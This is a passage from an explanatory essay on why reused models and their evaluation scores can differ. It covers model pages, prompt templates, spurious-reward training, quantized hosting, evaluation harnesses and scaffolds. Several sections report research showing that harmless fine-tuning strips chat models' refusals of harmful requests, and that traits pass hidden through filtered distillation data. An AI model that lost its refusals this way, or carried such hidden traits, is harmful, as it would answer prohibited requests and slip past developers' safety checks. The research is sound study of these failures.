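| Compressed copy | Link to the child's page | The base model's template | None, only the memory required |

Someone who downloads the compressed copy can find the base model's warning by following two links. She has good reason to read it, because a question about a faulty kettle can easily become one about electric shocks. But the customer conversations are not linked. If they were all in English, or all about kettles, she could discover that only by asking the firm or testing the model.

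The prompt template is a more serious problem because the one on the compressed copy's page is wrong. The firm never updated the template in the tokenizer's settings, and the program that wrote the page copied it from there. With the wrong template, the model will still answer, but perhaps less accurately than it did in the firm's tests. A researcher who counted completed fields would rate this page above the fine-tuned model's page, even though the fine-tuned model's page does not mislead anyone about the template.

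If the firm had trained with the base model's markers, the same omission from its page would have done little harm, because software that reads the template from the tokenizer's settings would have applied the right one. An audit of the pages alone could not distinguish these two cases.

The firm's engineers know which template they used, because their product applies it to every customer's question. But the product's code is private, so the correct template does not appear in any public repository.

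## Experiments that move a pretrained model into a new setting

A repository page can show that a licence or a template changed between a model and its copy, but not whether the change affected the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers run a model under two conditions and compare the results. Between conditions, they have changed the fine-tuning data, the base model, the company that runs the model and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message.

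### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Producers usually train their chat models to refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes such a model on harmless data might reasonably expect it to keep refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this expectation on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned both models for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to talk about pictures.

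Before and after, they gave each model the same 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
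| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama and Alpaca, this was an increase from one answer to 53. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after and followed the official training recipe for Llama, so neither a change of prompt nor careless settings can explain the result. The LLaVA-Instruct figure is harder to interpret because they connected an image encoder to the model as well as fine-tuning it.

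Both models became consistently worse at refusing requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than requests in other categories, so a company that checked only one of those other categories could easily miss the problem. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

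Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar loss in models that take audio input. But the Gemma and Llama models are small and date from 2024, so it is uncertain how much safety the largest current models would lose.

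Researchers disagree about the cause. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning may also pull a model back towards its pretraining, which involved far more data.

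The audio study found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the models able to detect harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a compatible mechanism, in which fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns detection into refusal. That would also explain why refusals are fairly easy to restore. If this mechanism is right, a probe on the model's internal activations might still detect every harmful request while the model answers them.

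### The prompt template as a hidden condition

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt for fine-tuning and testing, which isolated the effect of fine-tuning but covered only one of the ways a company might set up its model. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) varied the prompt template at each stage. It found that models kept more of their refusals when developers fine-tuned without a safety prompt (an instruction to avoid harmful answers) and added one at deployment than when they followed the common practice of using the same template at both stages.

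This is surprising because developers normally try to make training resemble use. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model most under the template used during fine-tuning, so a different template partly restores the older behaviour.

The safety of such a model depends on text that is not in its weights. Someone who downloads the weights without the safety prompt could get a less safe model than the one its developers tested. The same could happen if a colleague notices that the two templates differ, assumes this is a mistake and deletes the extra instruction.

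### Results that depend on the base model

Researchers reuse training methods as well as models, often developing a method on one base model and assuming it will work on others. Much recent work of this kind uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

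In GRPO, a common version of the method, how much training raises or lowers an answer's probability depends on how its reward *r* compares with the rewards of the other answers in its group. Each answer gets an "advantage" of (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), using the group's mean and standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

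In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones, including a coin toss. Even with the coin toss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, improved greatly from its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One would expect the model to learn nothing useful from a coin toss, which favours right and wrong answers equally and so makes the average advantage of a right answer zero.

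| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other models with the same setup. The poor rewards often helped other Qwen models but almost never helped Meta's Llama 3 or the Allen Institute's OLMo2, and sometimes made them worse. Two published training methods that use very few correct answers also produced large gains on Qwen and often none elsewhere. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit that reward for an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

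#### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35% for the others, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers.

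One experiment tested whether the habit of writing code caused the improvement by making models, without further training, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It also fell, from 41.6% to 22.2%, for Qwen2.5-7B, the general model in the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in most of its answers, but its answers without code were more accurate.

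The habit of using Python can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500.

Rewards assigned by coin toss don't favour code, so something else must favour the model's habit of writing it. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how much training can raise the probability of a word in one round. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already does often.

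Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. Shao and colleagues had found no such improvement in their main runs without clipping, but said that the outcome varied greatly with the random seed. The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

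#### Test questions in the training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, without being given the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

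They then generated new arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. This is good evidence that memorised questions contributed to the original result. But these long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways, and a behaviour that helps with one may not help with the other.

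Part of the gain may also come from the prompt, since an unsuitable prompt can lower the starting score and make many kinds of training look effective. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the starting scores of its base models, which had not learned to use it. Much of the later improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it got without the template. Shao's team found that even meaningless placeholder text could improve the model's score without training, and their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one irrelevant prompt gave a 19.4% improvement over Qwen's default prompt.

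#### Replies and newer tests

Chen and colleagues argued that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, does not explain the gains. In their experiments, random rewards also raised the score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been trained on the test questions, did not gain in the same way. This suggests that contamination is not enough to produce the effect. However, they say that the distilled model's base and teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result can't rule contamination out. One of the paper's authors works for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

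Their own explanation is that strong models write fewer wrong answers, so a coin toss rewards fewer of them. They calculate the expected damage from random rewards as *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, where *n* of *G* answers are right. For 16 answers, the damage is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But it is also 1.75 when two are right, so the formula alone does not explain why weak models fail to improve. A further theorem about which errors cause the damage applies only to models that are right more than half the time.

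In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much the starting model matters. They used two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developer had begun training it on more carefully chosen text. Both checkpoints learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, so only their starting weights differed. They ran each combination 16 times.

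| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of earlier checkpoint | Average gain of later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The first row is weak evidence because one run, in which the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%, accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 runs must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. The second row is stronger evidence because the later checkpoint's average would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

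The test problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorised them. It may still have trained on similar problems, since the later stage of its training included text chosen for particular tasks. OLMo2 was also among the families that did not benefit from random rewards in the original study, which suggests that a model's family is only a rough guide.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A later OLMo-2 checkpoint that started at 20.5% still reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn from, so it probably brought out an ability the model already had.

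Other researchers are more sceptical about the effect or more confident that it comes from memory. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently help and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers, and identifies layers of the network that seem to be involved. But it counts any question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper needs to prove.

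A model's existing tendencies also seem to matter when the rewards are correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the newer Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35% of the trained version's gain on 120 competition problems. Using the trained version's word at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5%.

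The cause is still unsettled, and habits, memorised questions and unsuitable prompts could all contribute. Someone who wants to reuse a training method can test it on their own base model without knowing the cause, using a coin toss as a control and test problems newer than the model.

### The same weights from another company

Many people who use an open model pay a company to host it and assume they are getting the weights its producer published and tested. The host may have quantized the weights to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text or made a mistake in the settings. These changes are hard to notice because a model's answers vary from one request to the next even when nothing is wrong.

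Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such differences. An auditor sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy of the weights, and collects several answers from each. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. It then calculates

average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the hosted answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

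Suppose the only possible answers are A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, while the hosted model gives A 90% of the time. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.5, two hosted answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the two models were the same, the expected result would be zero. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly runs the same calculation on two sets of reference answers and checks how often the result is at least as large.

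Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a smaller change.

An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints, each run by one of nine companies and serving one of four Llama models. The audit flagged an endpoint only if the endpoint's answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. The 11 flagged endpoints were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

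Some of the differences were large. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But the test detects any difference in answers, whether or not they are worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

Passing the test does not prove that a host uses the original weights. Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, yet all of its endpoints passed. The changes may have been too small to detect, particularly since the audit compared characters instead of tokens, which makes the test less sensitive. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

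The hosts knew what they had changed, but only Together AI and Fireworks had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Such changes can also distort research. HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, tests models through other companies' services, so a low score may reflect the host's copy rather than the producer's weights.

These results are more than two years old, and a host can replace its copy at any time, so they probably don't describe what the same companies serve today. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three "shadow" services, which resell access to other companies' models. Answers from one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. Because these models are closed, the reference was OpenAI's own service and not a published file. Unlike a host that quantizes Llama, the reseller may be offering another model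 altogether. A producer of open weights can reduce honest mistakes by giving hosts a conformance test to run before they offer the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer behaviour that nobody intended to teach. Cloud and colleagues (2025) used the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student model picks up a trait from teacher output that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure to find out when this happens.

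Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a student model on these examples, without showing it the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the teacher's animal.

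The filter rules out the possibility that the student learned the trait from the word "cat". The untrained student's answers provide a baseline, since a model may favor cats anyway. Cloud and colleagues also tried different base models for the teacher and the student, and found that the trait did not reliably pass between them. This suggests that the numbers affect only a student whose weights respond to them in much the same way as the teacher's, rather than containing a general message about cats that any model could learn from.

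Later work suggests how the trait passes from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues describe one hypothesis, that models entangle some words and numbers, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes through the few places where the teacher and student would have chosen different digits. When they excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared.

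#### Replications

Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended heavily on how they fine-tuned the student. They used LoRA, a popular way to train an adapter. LoRA adds (*α*/*r*)*BA* to a table of weights *W*₀, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, *α* sets the strength of the change, and *r*, the rank, limits its complexity. For a 4,000 × 4,000 table, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

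The trait transferred best at middling ranks, with the best rank being 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The original study used rank 8 for its open models, so it missed some preferences that transfer only at higher ranks.

The system prompt mattered even more. The table shows how often the student named a wolf after training on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves. The untrained model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

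| System prompt in fine-tuning | LoRA rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% (no prompt) |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 8 | 97.9% | 0.9% (Qwen's default) |

Both rows use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt. The researchers also switched the adapter on and off at individual words. Switching it off only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect. The student had apparently learned to show the preference when the prompt contained a word that had been present throughout its fine-tuning.

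Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA. This fits their experiments with open models but may be too broad, because the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also commonly used to adapt models, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still reach many users. However, a preference for wolves is harmless and easy to measure, and these experiments do not show how often ordinary distillation passes on more serious traits.

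### What a user could have predicted

The models in these experiments usually kept their general abilities and many of their habits, but were more likely to lose behaviour that depended on a later stage of training or on a particular prompt. Since 2023, developers who fine-tune a chat model have had good reason to expect weaker refusals, but they could not have predicted from harmless training data how much weaker the refusals would be, or for which requests.

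Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its output on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After just 42 training steps, their test distinguished the fine-tuned model's answers from the original's more than half the time.

A benchmark score is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to further training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. As with underspecification, models with equal scores differed in an important way, but here the difference came from the stage of pretraining rather than a random seed.

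Differences between hosts could not be predicted from the model's name, but Gao and colleagues could find them for less than a dollar per audit. Subliminal traits are the hardest to detect. Reading the training numbers would not reveal them, and even a developer who happened to ask about wolves could miss the trait if she tested the model with the wrong system prompt.

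## Experiments that keep the model and change the evaluation harness

Two teams can measure different scores for a model even when the host serves exactly the released weights, because a score also depends on the evaluation harness. A harness has many settings, and people who publish a score often state only a few of them.

### The parts of a harness

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four evaluation harnesses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each harness worded the instructions in its prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores from a single implementation varied about as much. That much variation is unsurprising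 with only 198 questions, since a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

The prompt may also include solved examples. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, evaluators usually give five, but not always in the same order.

Longer tasks also require tools. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, a model must fix a reported bug in a real software project. The model reads files and runs commands through a scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies its tools, its standing instructions and its history of earlier steps. Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line and stops when the history fills the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten the history when it gets long.

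Most harnesses limit a model's time, memory or answer length. Epoch found that properly evaluating gpt-oss 120B on GPQA-Diamond takes more than 32,000 tokens, which is more than some hosts allow.

The harness then has to find the answer in the model's text, usually by searching for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. A model that writes "I'd go with (B)" may get no credit unless the search also covers that phrasing.

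Evaluators have to decide how to score a task that crashed. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 350 of those 477 would score 73.4% on the problems it attempted but 70% on the full set. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) excludes tasks lost to infrastructure faults from the total, while *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) counts them as failures. Either choice is reasonable, but readers comparing the two papers' scores need to know that they differ in this way.

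### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's public ranking of open models than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to different ways of running MMLU, a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Meta had adapted code from the test's creators at UC Berkeley, the ranking used EleutherAI's harness, and Stanford's HELM had a third version.

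The prompts differed slightly, and so did the scoring rules. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to "Glucose" as the first word of its reply, 0.25 to "A", 0.12 to "C" and less to "B" and "D".

The Berkeley code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. "A" has the highest, so the code marks the answer correct. HELM uses the most likely word overall, which is "Glucose", and marks the answer wrong.

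EleutherAI's version at the time compared the probabilities of the complete answers. Suppose the model gives the words after the letter a probability of 0.02 for A and 0.10 for the shorter answer, C. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 and 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, so C scores higher and the model gets no point. Evaluators can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens. If A has ten tokens and C has five, the results are ln(0.005)/10 = −0.53 and ln(0.012)/5 = −0.88, so A scores higher again.

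Hugging Face ran all three versions on the same eight models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranked third under the Berkeley and HELM versions but first under EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX did little better than guessing under the first two versions but gained about 7 points under EleutherAI's, while LLaMA 65B lost 15. Adding a constant therefore could not convert EleutherAI's scores into either of the other sets.

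The Berkeley and HELM scores were close despite their different rules, probably because the five examples in the prompt led most models to reply with a letter. EleutherAI's use of complete answers most likely caused the larger gap, but its prompt also differed, and Hugging Face did not test the two changes separately.

Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the Berkeley scores, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Even a score labelled "MMLU on EleutherAI's harness" is therefore ambiguous without a version number. Scores on simple tests seem to have become more consistent since then, as Epoch found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

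### Memory limits and faulty hosts

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives models tasks to complete on a command line, and its makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's engineers used each recommendation as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. Their system stopped any task that exceeded its memory limit, even for a moment, while the host behind the official leaderboard tolerated brief excesses. Although Anthropic followed the written recommendations, its test was stricter than the one that produced the public scores.

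The engineers then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six different limits. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times that limit, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40). Most of the interrupted tasks would have failed anyway. When the engineers removed the limit, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit (p < 0.01).

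The larger gain came from tasks that models could now approach differently. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under the strict limit, this used up the memory before they had written any code for the task. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model's usual approach over another's.

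The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests doubting leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It saw the same pattern in several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Evaluators have less control when they reach open models through outside hosts. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts rejected requests that came too quickly, and others cut answers short. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass Amazon Bedrock the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same performance.

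These faults can occur even when the host uses the original weights, so a low score isn't good evidence of quantization. Epoch's experiment probably exaggerates their effect on published scores, because Epoch counted a request as wrong if it still failed after three retries. Epoch normally makes sure no such errors remain in the results it publishes. The faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

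### What a model can remember between moves

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. ARC Prize, the organisation that makes the benchmark, uses a deliberately minimal harness for every company's models. OpenAI examined that harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

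OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which its products retain. In its own test, OpenAI kept this reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the harness.

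But ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested OpenAI's next model on games that are not fully public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score in September 2026 as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that retains reasoning and uses compaction. Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter.

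News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the 7.8% came from the standard harness and that TNW had itself published the same comparison. With the standard harness for both, Astra still scores far higher (62.7% against 7.8%), but nearly 40 points of the reported gap came from changing the harness and the reasoning setting.

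### Changing the scaffold in coding tests

A model has to learn as it plays ARC-AGI-3, so losing its earlier reasoning would hurt its performance. The evidence from coding tests is more mixed. Epoch reports that changing the scaffold can alter scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

#### When the context window is small

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a scaffold Lewis had built. In the control, the model received its full history at every step, and the run stopped when the history filled the context window. In the other, the scaffold shortened old tool output as the window filled and, when the model kept repeating itself, prompted it to try something else. It also guarded against some predictable mistakes in commands.

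With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the changes raised the number of tasks the open model Qwen3.6 solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Three other models also solved more tasks. But with a window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks in the control and 101 with the changes.

The control configuration works well only if the window is large enough for the task, so someone who tested it only with a large window would have no reason to expect problems. Lewis's result is good evidence that a scaffold matters when the window is too small, but weak evidence about scaffolds in general. Each configuration had one run per task, and Lewis changed several features together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

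#### Similar scores at different costs

In a study in the ICML 2026 programme, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. The largest difference was between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 18 points. Zero was well inside the other intervals.

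One of the paper's tables gives MiniMax a 38% pass rate with Goose, which implies 19 solved tasks, but a table of failures lists 17. Using the second table's counts, the largest gap would be 10 percentage points, which is still weak evidence of a difference with only 50 tasks.

The difference in tokens per solved task was much larger. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Vats and Golev therefore argue that comparisons should cover pairs of model and scaffold, not models alone.

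The 40-fold figure may be too high, though. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn. A model normally receives its instructions and history again at every turn, and Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone took about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, one of the simplest scaffolds. Goose's count may omit some of this repeated text. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

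A difference in tokens also overstates the difference in cost. Hosts charge much less for text they have recently processed, and nearly all the input in Liu and Han's runs was such text. Liu and Han calculated from list prices that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, and less than 10% more for others.

#### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

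Liu and Han also tested whether changing the scaffold alters the results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did a change of scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Many of these changes cancel out in the pass rate because some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

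A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. The researchers would have reported a statistically significant difference if they had done only the second run.

Some differences were too large to dismiss. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other scaffolds, probably because Claude Code prompted it to continue when a reply reached the length limit and OpenCode did not. OpenCode ended 34 tasks at that limit, and the model failed 33 of them. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better on the hardest tasks with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, so neither model's results could have shown which scaffold would suit the other.

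*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 642 tasks. Switching among three scaffolds changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2 points, but Inkling's score ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Across all nine combinations, the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a model solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. Both shares are small because most of the variance came from differences between tasks and from chance.

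Two of the three scaffolds failed to install on some test machines until the researchers added missing software. This kind of incompatibility does little harm because everyone notices it.

Training may make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its low ARC-AGI-3 scores. In both cases, good performance came to depend on the training setup, and inspecting the weights does not reveal that dependence.

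### One harness or several

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so any difference in score comes from the models. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Adapting the harness to each model makes models harder to compare, and Epoch warns that this can become tuning for the test. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good harnesses on a test where each score has a standard error of 3 points, and publishes the best result. If the errors are independent, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival who tried only one harness would not have.

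The main argument for adapting the harness to each model is that a common harness may not be neutral. One that discards earlier reasoning puts models that rely on it at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators use the settings in its products. This is reasonable for predicting how those products will behave, but it also lets OpenAI choose the conditions under which its own models are tested.

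The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for its own software should use the scaffold it will deploy, and a laboratory that wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the harness to that model. For a public ranking, a common harness seems the better default, provided that evaluators check how often each model hits a limit on time, memory or length. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled scores from both kinds of harness, which costs more but serves both purposes. In every case, readers need a record of the settings, ideally in a shared format.

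The repeated runs suggest that, for coding, a common scaffold usually does less harm than the ARC-AGI-3 results might imply. Evaluators who report a small difference between scaffolds should also publish a second run of the same scaffold, as Liu and Han recommend.

### Tests that fail correct answers

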